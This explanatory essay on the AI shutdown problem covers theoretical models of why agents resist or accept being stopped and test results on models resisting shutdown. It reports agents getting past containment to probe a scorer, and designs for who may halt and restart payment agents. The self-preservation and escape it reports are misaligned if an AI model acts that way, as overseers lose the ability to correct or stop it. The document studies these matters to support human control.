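Suppose a developer trains an agent to pay as many invoices as possible in a day. It will pay 300 if it runs until five o'clock, but only 120 if a clerk halts it at noon. Training that rewards a higher total may therefore also reward keeping the clerk away from the stop control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell on this incentive: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent doesn't need to be conscious or fear death to behave this way.

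A different scoring rule can reverse the incentive. If the agent gains one point for a correct payment and loses 50 for a wrong one, and each remaining payment has a 3% chance of being wrong, then each further payment lowers its expected score by about half a point (0.97 − 1.5 = −0.53). The agent then scores best if somebody stops it immediately, and it might even cause trouble to get itself stopped.

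In this literature, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses that outcome when it can. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent. MuZero is easy to shut down because it has no information about its off-switch and no way to interfere with it, but an agent with an email account and administrator rights may have both.

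Researchers disagree about how common the incentive to avoid a halt would be. Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that it would be widespread, because shutdown closes off options. If an agent can reach three outcomes by continuing and one by shutting down, and every ranking of the four is equally likely, shutdown ranks first only a quarter of the time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the behaviour of most conceivable agents reveals little about any particular agent, and that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat.

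*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that an agent may have several goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the gain from continuing. Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that training does not constrain behaviour in situations the agent has never met. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

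These are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable. But Thorstad is mainly disputing the claim that people would struggle to stop an agent from causing an existential catastrophe. Much less serious resistance would still be a problem for the wholesaler, for example if one agent in fifty kept trying to send payments after a stop order.

### Learning from interruptions

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so interruptions can affect what it learns. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In one of their examples, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns more reward. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in.

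Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting indoors and 10 for fetching from outside, but its owner interrupts half the fetching trips because of rain, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Fetching then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner only wanted to keep it dry and didn't mean to discourage fetching. Another agent might similarly learn to avoid its supervisor or disable its stop button.

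Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do, so that it ends up with the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the total reward to expect after taking an action. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

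- **Q-learning:** reward now + γ × the estimate for the best action available next
- **Sarsa:** reward now + γ × the estimate for the action actually taken next

The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and can be set to 1 for a job this short. Going outside earns no points by itself. Once outside, the robot can fetch a box for 10 points or return empty-handed for none. An interruption forces it to return.

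| Method | Learned value of going outside | Learned value of sorting | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 6 | Fetch |
| Sarsa | 5 | 6 | Sort |
| Modified Sarsa | 10 | 6 | Fetch |

Q-learning calculates its estimate as if the robot will take the best action next, so a forced return doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa averages in the forced returns, which biases its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version removes this bias by replacing the forced action with the one the robot would have chosen by itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the result also needs limits on how often interruptions occur. If people stopped the robot on every trip, it would never discover that fetching earns 10.

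The guarantee covers only what the agent learns. Something outside the agent still has to force the interruption, and an agent that has learned to ignore interruptions has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. It might break the mechanism by accident and carry on.

The result also doesn't transfer directly to the wholesaler's agents. Developers mostly train language models on the rewards of runs the model has completed, which resembles Sarsa. If they scored every halted run as a failure, they could recreate the robot's bias. They could leave halted runs out of the training data, but they would then need a separate penalty for the behaviour that led to the halt.

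### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility teaches an agent to disregard halts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason why an agent might welcome them. In their game, a robot is trying to produce as much value as possible for a person, but is uncertain how valuable a proposed action would be. If u is the action's value to the person, the robot has three choices:

- **Act immediately**, which is worth the average value of the action, E[u].
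- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer**, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

If the person always decides correctly, she allows the action when u is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, which has a value of 0. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], the average of the larger of u and 0. This is never less than E[u] or 0, and it is greater than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

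For example, a batch of payments might be worth +10 to the wholesaler if the invoices are genuine and −8 if they are not, with equal odds:

Act: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1

Defer: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The clerk's decision adds 4 points, because she blocks the bad batches. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the batch is good or bad:

Defer: 0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × (−8) × e = 5 − 9e

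With equal odds, asking the clerk is better than acting as long as 5 − 9e is greater than 1, so the clerk's error rate e must be below 4/9, or about 44%.

The margin shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that the invoices are genuine:

| Agent's confidence that the batch is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless clerk | Deferring is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
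| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

If the agent is 100% certain that its action is right, the clerk has nothing to add, and even a slight chance that the clerk will make a mistake makes deferring look worse than acting. This is dangerous when the agent is wrong.

When acting is worth more than switching off, as in every row of the table, a missed stop only leads to the payment the agent would have made anyway, while a false stop loses the value of a good batch. Such an agent therefore has no reason to avoid a clerk who approves everything, but it may have reason to avoid a careful one who sometimes blocks good work.

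Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise stresses that a robot cannot always trust people to be rational. For a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the original paper derives a general formula:

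Gain from deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × P

R measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value of the action. P is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain increases with the robot's uncertainty and her responsiveness, and decreases as the expected loss from being overruled grows.

In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. When it was more uncertain than that, it produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. These results suggest that developers should not simply make their agents very uncertain.

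The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The wholesaler's agent, which can email suppliers, has many other sources.

Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the game. He showed that the incentive to obey can disappear if developers build a wrong assumption about people's values into the agent. Suppose they forget about fraud, so the agent considers only the possibilities that a batch is worth +10 or +2. When the clerk orders a stop, the agent can explain the order only as her error. The stop order therefore fails when the design is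 faulty, which is when people most need it. Carey wanted obedience to depend on a small component that people can check, so that it would survive errors elsewhere.

The natural reply is to have the agent allow for problems missing from its model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work, and advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately. If the agent also allows a 5% chance of some unspecified problem that would lose 100 points, acting is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7, while deferring to a faultless clerk is worth 5.7. A stop order then has a possible explanation other than human error again. But somebody has to choose the 5% and the 100. If they are too small, the agent loses its incentive to defer, and if they are too large, it asks permission for everything. Allowing for unknown problems makes the design less fragile, but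 it doesn't give Carey the simple component he asked for.

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts only if any subagents also stop. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a standard called shutdown instructability, which requires an agent to shut down whenever asked, to make sure people ask when continuing would be harmful on average, and never to cause harm by shutting down. An agent cannot meet the last condition by itself. The oil train at Lac-Mégantic would have failed it because shutting down the locomotive released the brakes.

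### Utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) gives the best-known formulation of the wider problem. As Thorstad summarises it, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

One of the methods they examined is utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's. It adds a correction to the agent's score so that a halt costs it nothing. If finishing the job is worth 10 points and a halt is worth 0, the agent receives an extra 10 when somebody halts it. For any probability p of a halt, its expected score is

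p × (0 + 10) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10

An indifferent agent gains nothing by making a halt more or less likely, so it has no reason to keep the stop button working. If repairing the button would lower its score by one point, the agent leaves it broken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best achievable result as a robot indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off.

A less obvious fault of the correction is that it makes up for every loss a halt would cause, so the agent plans as if nobody will halt it. The wholesaler's agent could send thirty payments one at a time, recording each in the ledger, or send them together to save a small fee and update the ledger at the end. If a halt is likely, sending them one at a time is much safer, but an indifferent agent chooses the batch. It will not resist a halt, but it may leave the accounts in a state that makes halting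 harmful.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley addresses the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems show why these requirements conflict.

**Preferences lead to interference.** An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Suppose finishing is worth 10 and shutdown 4, and the chance of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. The expected value is then 7 for leaving the button alone and 9.4 for interfering. The theorem has six conditions. Most require ordinary consistency, such as ranking A above C if the agent ranks A above B and B above C. The most debatable condition is that the agent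 has no preference about interfering in itself.

**Useful agents have many such preferences.** For example, an agent might look for facts and prefer finding more to finding fewer. If it can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run, there are 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If it treats three facts in a short run as equal to three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Thornley proves that it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

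**Patient agents will accept losses to interfere with shutdown.** A useful agent has to accept some losses now for larger gains later. If it would give up 50 facts at this step to find 101 at the next, it would also give up 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown.

According to Thornley, people can be sure that an agent won't interfere with the shutdown button only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. He doubts that the obvious approach, training the agent to dislike interfering, can provide this assurance. Training might make the agent averse only to the kinds of interference that trainers thought of. The aversion might also be strong enough in training but too weak later, when the agent has unusually much to gain by interfering. Nobody understands these systems well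 enough to rule out either possibility.

Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request can change a preference. As in the off-switch game, a request to stop is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will treat ignoring a request differently from acting when nobody has made one. This is a fair criticism of the first theorem, which includes a button but no request, and it shows that a useful agent need not resist being stopped. But Thorstad has seen his dog obey in many situations like the next one it will face, and Thornley's doubts about how far a trained aversion extends apply equally to trained obedience.

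### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that violate a different condition, completeness. An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, it either prefers one or values both exactly equally. The proposed agents have preferences only between runs of the same length. If a run ends at noon, such an agent prefers having paid 120 invoices to having paid 100, but it has no preference between a run that ends at noon with 100 paid and one that ends at five with 300 paid.

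Having no preference between two runs is different from valuing them equally. An agent that valued both equally would prefer the longer one if it came with one more invoice. An agent with a gap in its preferences would still have no preference after that bonus was added, so it would have no reason to give anything up for either outcome. Thornley proves that, under some other conditions, an agent with this pattern of preferences pursues the best expected result while ignoring how likely each run length is.

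In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents for this behaviour with a special reward, building on earlier experiments with simpler agents. In a typical task, the agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can step on a button that postpones the end of the game. It plays the same grid repeatedly and earns less for the coins each time it chooses a game length it has chosen before. It therefore does best by choosing short and long games about equally often and collecting as many coins as it can in each.

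The researchers use two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of unpredictability:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

When a game has two possible lengths, the first measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures in these grids. Cullen and colleagues also extend the method to large language models.

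Thorstad's main criticism is that an agent can be perfectly useful by this definition and still achieve less than an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent always prolongs the game and collects ten. A neutral agent does so half the time and averages 5.5, yet both have a perfect usefulness score. He calls the difference a safety tax and notes that it has no upper limit, because the long game could contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

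The loss in usefulness depends on how much the agent can influence its own running time. The wholesaler decides when its payment runs end, so it might lose very little. A delivery robot that has to recharge to finish its round could lose much more, because a fully neutral robot has no reason to recharge. A neutral agent also wouldn't use resources to repair a broken stop button, a fault this design shares with utility indifference. The largest uncertainty is whether a pattern learned in small tasks would hold when the agent has a long job and real tools.

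### Absolute priority for the stop command

A developer could also keep the agent's ordinary goals and rank the stop command above them. A fixed penalty for ignoring the command is not enough, because an agent that loses 1,000 points for disobeying will still disobey when the rest of the job is worth 1,100.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a machine that helps a person whose preferences it does not fully know, and attaches a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to every act. As Perez explains, the paper proves that no ordinary scale of values can make disobedience always impermissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. It proposes lexical priority instead. The agent first compares whether each action respects the stop command, and considers the value of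 the task only if the actions are equal in that respect. No task can then be valuable enough to justify ignoring the command.

The key assumption, in the words Perez quotes, is that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". An agent that stops all its work at once may leave ten payments without a recorded result. The rule doesn't resolve those payments, so the gateway and the people around the agent have to.

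Giving stop orders absolute priority can also cause problems when the priority covers small probabilities. If the agent must above all minimise the chance of missing a stop order, reducing that chance from one in a million to one in two million outweighs any amount of work, and the agent could spend the whole day checking for messages. Limiting the rule to orders that have arrived avoids this, though it still relies on the gateway to reject forged orders.

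### An agent that aims to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer suggests making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The agent does useful work if it is too weak to shut itself down. If it is capable enough to defeat its restrictions, it uses that ability to shut itself down, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high. In another version, people promise to shut the agent down once it has done a reasonable job.

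*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* points out that an agent that shuts itself down immediately is fairly safe but not very useful. The secondary goal is meant to make the agent useful, but only while it cannot reach its primary goal. Conitzer also worries that an agent pursuing shutdown might do something destructive, or first create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

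A less dramatic risk, which follows from Thornley's first theorem, is that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it. If the wholesaler halts any agent that pays an invoice twice, an agent that wants to be halted has a reason to pay one twice. The version with a promise reduces this risk if good work leads to shutdown sooner and more reliably than bad work.

According to Perez, the guarantee holds only if developers "will in fact immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point". This is a weak basis for a safety guarantee in a competitive industry. A firm whose new model keeps switching itself off is more likely to treat this as a defect than as a warning, and may adjust the model until it stays on.

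### How current models behave in tests

Some current AI models have resisted being shut down in contrived tests, and how often they do so depends heavily on their instructions. Thorstad describes a study of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues, in which the three most capable resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to accept shutdown. An explicit user instruction to accept shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

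A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply or why the model was being shut down. This suggests that much of the original resistance came from confusion about which instruction mattered more, and it supports making stop orders clear. But wording is an unreliable safeguard. Perez notes that most models in Schlatter and colleagues' study became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to rank higher.

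Rates of resisting shutdown are lower in more ordinary situations. Perez cites *The Shadow Self* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in realistic, harmless scenarios and found a rate of 15.8%. This was among the lowest for any misbehaviour in the study. The rate for minimising effort, for example, was 26%.

Neither set of figures can predict how often the wholesaler's agents would resist. The contrived tests put models in unusual situations, and Schlatter and colleagues used only one kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm. The benign scenarios are closer to normal work, but they are still a benchmark, and models often treat such scenarios as possible tests. Many of the models also date from 2025. Perez observes that nobody has measured a rate in real use. Even so, 15.8% is worryingly high. At that rate, an average of about 32 agents in a fleet of two hundred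 would resist, though shared faults could put the number close to zero on one day and close to two hundred on another.

Perez argues that the July attack on Hugging Face shows resistance outside the laboratory. The agents did get past limits meant to contain them, but METR and Redwood's investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, which is different from trying to avoid a halt. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online post on the work of Cullen and colleagues, describes today's agents as too weak for their resistance to shutdown to be an immediate threat. That may be right about resistance, but such agents were still able to break into Hugging Face.

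Halting agents at random points in many kinds of ordinary work would provide better evidence. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any agent's run into a shutdown test, which could make this much easier. The wholesaler could include such tests in its drills and should repeat them whenever it changes models.

### What a cooperative agent adds to external controls

External halts need no cooperation from the agent, but they can still fail. Suppose the wholesaler's halt fails in 5% of cases when an agent does nothing to prevent it, and in 50% when an agent resists. If 16% of agents resist and the rest stop when told to, the halt fails in 0.16 × 50% = 8% of all cases. If better training reduced the share that resist to 1%, the halt would fail in 0.5% of all cases. Drills with passive agents would have shown a 5% failure rate both before and after that training.

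A disposition to accept a halt also works where the operator has no controls. An agent's helpers may be running on a server the operator has forgotten about, with a login nobody has cancelled. They will still stop if a halt order reaches them and they accept it. The disposition is part of the model's weights, so it goes wherever the model goes. However, a thief or hostile user with a copy of the weights can train it away, as they can other safeguards.

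A cooperative agent can make the clean-up easier too. It can list the ten payments still waiting for an answer and the helpers it started, although staff should check the list against the bank's records. The agent also has to recognise who is entitled to order it to stop, which depends partly on the developer's written rules about whom the model obeys.

External controls still need to be just as strong, because nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it will accept a halt in a situation it has never met. Perez concludes that stopping has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter. Strong controls also make the agent's disposition matter less. In Thornley's first theorem, an agent interferes with the button because interfering changes the chance of a shutdown. If the wholesaler's agent has no access to the gateway's settings, the bank login or the clerk who gives the order, interfering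 cannot change that chance, so the agent has no reason to try even if it would prefer to keep running.

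## Who may order a stop, and who may restart

Blocking an agent's access to the gateway's settings doesn't determine which people may change them. At the wholesaler, the clerk who spots a double payment wants the agents stopped, while the manager who promised to clear the month-end backlog wants them running. Outside firms can also stop parts of the system for their own reasons.

| Party | In the payment case | What it can stop alone | What it cannot stop |
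|---|---|---|---|
| User | A clerk who gives the agents invoices | The tasks she assigned | Agents working for other clerks |
| Deployer | The wholesaler | Its own agents, logins and gateway | Payments the bank has already completed |
| Developer | The firm that trained the model | The model, for one customer or for all | A harness that switches to another model |
| Infrastructure operator | The company that rents out the servers | Everything on those servers | Copies running elsewhere |

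### When orders conflict

Suppose the developer withdraws the model one afternoon to fix a security flaw, and overnight the wholesaler's staff stop the agents because of double payments. Restoring the model the next morning should not restart the agents.

In industrial maintenance, each fitter working on a machine puts a personal padlock on the power switch, and the machine cannot start until everyone has removed their own lock. The gateway could similarly keep a list of holds, each with a name and a reason, and pass no payments until the list is empty. Any party could stop the payments, but none could cancel another's hold. The wholesaler would also need a procedure for removing a hold when its owner is away.

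Two orders to stop can also conflict. The server company may want to cut off the harness immediately because of suspicious traffic, while the wholesaler wants ten minutes to find out what happened to payments that the bank has not confirmed. A rule that stopping takes priority over continuing doesn't resolve this, because both firms want to stop and disagree only about when. They could agree in advance that the server company will first block every connection except the one to the bank, then block that one ten minutes later.

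Firms that share a deployment will probably have to agree by contract to cooperate in stopping it, because Perez found no legal instrument that obliges them to. Voluntary cooperation can work for a while. When the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would quit.

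A bank or website that deals with somebody else's agent may want to block it too, but its right to do so can be uncertain. In 2000, eBay's technical barriers failed to keep out a crawler, a program that automatically collects web pages, and a US court ordered the crawler's owner to stay away. When LinkedIn blocked a company called hiQ from collecting its users' data, however, hiQ obtained a court order against the block. LinkedIn eventually won on the basis of its user agreement, after a dispute of more than five years. Perez expects disputes about blocking AI agents to start from cases like these. A bank would therefore benefit from stating its right to block agents in its terms of service.

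### Wide and narrow rights to stop

Anyone may stop an escalator in an emergency, but when a man was trapped on one at Davis station near Boston in February 2026, nobody did until a transit employee stepped in. Two riders had pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody called for help for about twenty minutes. After he died, the transit authority reminded the public that anyone may press the red button, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*.

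The same escalator caught another rider's clothing on July 31. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that a fellow rider pressed the button this time, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) identifies that rider as the person directly ahead of her. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes and notes that the authority had run a campaign about the buttons since the first accident. The right to stop the escalator was the same on both days. The campaign may have helped, though two accidents are too few to tell.

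Letting more people stop a system also makes misuse more likely. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

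Refineries need a narrower right because a sudden shutdown can cause an accident. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit, who knows how to shut it down safely, decides whether to order one.

On Toyota's assembly lines, workers and team leaders share the decision to stop. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops unless the leader solves the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station.

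| Arrangement | Who can raise the alarm | Who else decides | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator button | Anyone present | Nobody | The escalator has already stopped |
| Refinery rule | Any employee | The operator in charge | The plant keeps running |
| Stop cord | Any worker on the line | The team leader | The line stops |
| Passenger alarm between stations | Any passenger | The driver | The train keeps going |

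The last column matters most when the second person is busy, absent or reluctant. A stop cord works even if the team leader is at lunch, but a recommendation under the refinery rule may go unanswered.

Pausing payments is fairly safe, so the wholesaler can copy the stop cord and let clerks do it. In the earlier shutdown example, the agents made 90 payments an hour, about 18 of them duplicates. If a clerk has to spend 40 minutes finding a manager, the agents make another 12 duplicates. If she can pause them herself, they make almost none. A mistaken pause of 15 minutes would hold up about 22 payments, so even ten mistakes for every justified pause would delay only about 225 payments, each by at most 15 minutes. The wholesaler should accept those delays to avoid chasing twelve refunds.

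Shutting down the servers is riskier, since it can destroy records and leave payments unresolved. For that, the refinery rule is the better model.

### A hierarchy for the payment agents

The wholesaler could combine the two approaches as follows:

| Person | May do alone | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier or any employee | Report a suspected fault to the clerk on duty | The clerk, who records her reason |
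| Any clerk | Pause one agent or the whole fleet for 30 minutes | The payments supervisor, after checking the evidence |
| Payments supervisor | Halt any or all of the agents | Nobody, except through the restart procedure |
| Systems administrator | Shut down the servers if agents keep acting after a halt | Nobody, except through the restart procedure |
| Finance director | Halt any or all of the agents | Nobody, except through the restart procedure |

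The manager responsible for clearing the backlog is intentionally left out of the table. He can pause the agents like any other employee with a clerk's access, but he shouldn't be able to end someone else's pause, because he gains from every payment sent before the deadline.

The policy needs a rule for when nobody with the authority to decide responds to a pause. Suppose a clerk pauses the fleet at 14:00. The gateway alerts the supervisor at once and her deputy at 14:10. If neither has made a decision by 14:30, the pause becomes a halt. If the pause expired instead, the suspect agents would resume payments only because two people had missed their alerts. The drawback is that a false alarm on a Friday night could leave suppliers unpaid until Monday. The wholesaler can probably tolerate that delay, but a hospital would need someone on call who could make the decision.

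A clerk could also abuse her right by pausing the fleet every half hour. The gateway should therefore require new evidence before the same person pauses the same agents again, and it should record every pause. The supervisor can then look for patterns without punishing anyone for an honest mistake.

### Restarting on evidence

Aviation has a well-developed practice for returning a suspect system to service. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes. The US regulator lifted its ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again. In 2013 it had grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and required operators to modify the battery system by an approved method before further flight. Perez points out that neither grounding order set a return date or made return depend on finishing the accident investigation;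 the regulator wanted proof that the danger had been removed.

This is a demanding standard but a practical one for AI, since the operator may never learn exactly why a model made a particular mistake. The wholesaler could require four things before a restart:

1. Staff have accounted for every payment, including those that the bank had not confirmed.
2. They have found the cause, or added a control that blocks the harm whatever the cause. For example, the gateway could refuse a second payment against the same invoice number.
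3. Someone who did not make the repair has tested it with planted duplicates.
4. Five agents have run while a clerk checked each payment, followed by fifty, before all two hundred return.

The finance director and an auditor from outside the payments team would then both have to sign. If the finance director is away, her deputy can sign for her, but one person should never sign twice.

The trial with five agents can quickly reveal a frequent fault. Before the halt, about one payment in five was a duplicate. If the fault remained and affected payments independently at the same rate, the chance of 20 correct payments in a row would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But if the repair had only reduced the fault to one payment in a hundred, the agents would pass the same test 82% of the time. The later stages and the new control at the gateway are meant for these rarer faults.

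A repair can also leave the cause of a problem in place. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared server that its test agents had taken over in July, the new server was sound, but the agents had the same tendencies as before.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

A hierarchy like the wholesaler's works only if somebody has the authority to stop the system. Perez tested how often somebody does, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, he set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

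Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified each incident. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Perez wrote the rules for settling their disagreements before applying them to the whole set, and decided many of the difficult cases himself.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Withdrawing a system after the harm was over did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for instance, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but nobody had interrupted the harm.

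| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A built-in technical cutoff | 32 |
| **Total** | **241** |

Microsoft's chatbot Tay belongs to the largest group. The company took it offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages.

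In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified 506 as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technology. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Courts kept using it after researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, and no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it.

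The pattern reversed for agentic systems, a group in which Perez included self-driving cars and patrolling robots:

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

This may not mean that the wholesaler should worry more about technology than authority, because only 6 of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. A car that cannot recognise a lorry in time has a different problem from a payment agent whose owner can cancel its bank login. Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems, but Perez could not tell whether institutions were more wary of agentic systems or the systems were more dangerous.

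The study has serious weaknesses. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance agreement, their scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five.

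The database also contains only reported incidents. If an employee stops a system before it does any damage, the event rarely makes the news, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail to happen.

The finding about missing authority is especially sensitive to one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to classify deepfakes and similar online content as a legal problem, reasoning that the main gap was the lack of a duty to take the material down. When he reversed 78 cases that this rule had settled after the models disagreed, the share lacking authority fell from 80% to as low as 68%. But both models also cited the rule when explaining 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the share would fall to 41%. Reclassifying them all would go too far, because many victims do lack a way to compel removal, but the 80% figure is partly a product of the rule.

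Even where the classification is right, the people who wanted a stop usually lacked the authority to make the operator stop its system, though the operator could often have done so itself. A good internal hierarchy would not have helped much in those cases, because the people who wanted a stop were outside the firm.

### Whom the model should obey

Developers publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the business that built a product on the model, then instructions from the user. Under the spec, the model also should not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as a goal of its own.

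Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that use the model, and then to individual users. Claude should not undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. If a request to stop really comes from Anthropic, Claude may object but should comply. Claude should also be more suspicious of requests to loosen its behaviour than of requests to be more careful.

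That last rule is useful because a plain ranking can work badly for stop orders. If the wholesaler's standing instruction is to finish every invoice by five and a clerk types "stop" at three, a literal reading of a ranking that puts the business above the user favours the standing instruction, even though the wholesaler wants the agent to stop. A junior clerk should be able to stop the work, even though she has no right to change what the agent does next.

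Models also do not reliably follow the published ranking. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown tests, giving the shutdown instruction a higher rank often made it less effective. Perez concludes that an instruction, however firm, is only one more consideration the model weighs. The list of people who may stop the wholesaler's agents therefore belongs in the gateway, with a copy in the agents' instructions so that they can cooperate.

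### When companies stop their own work

Developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical capability level until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this level for cybersecurity.

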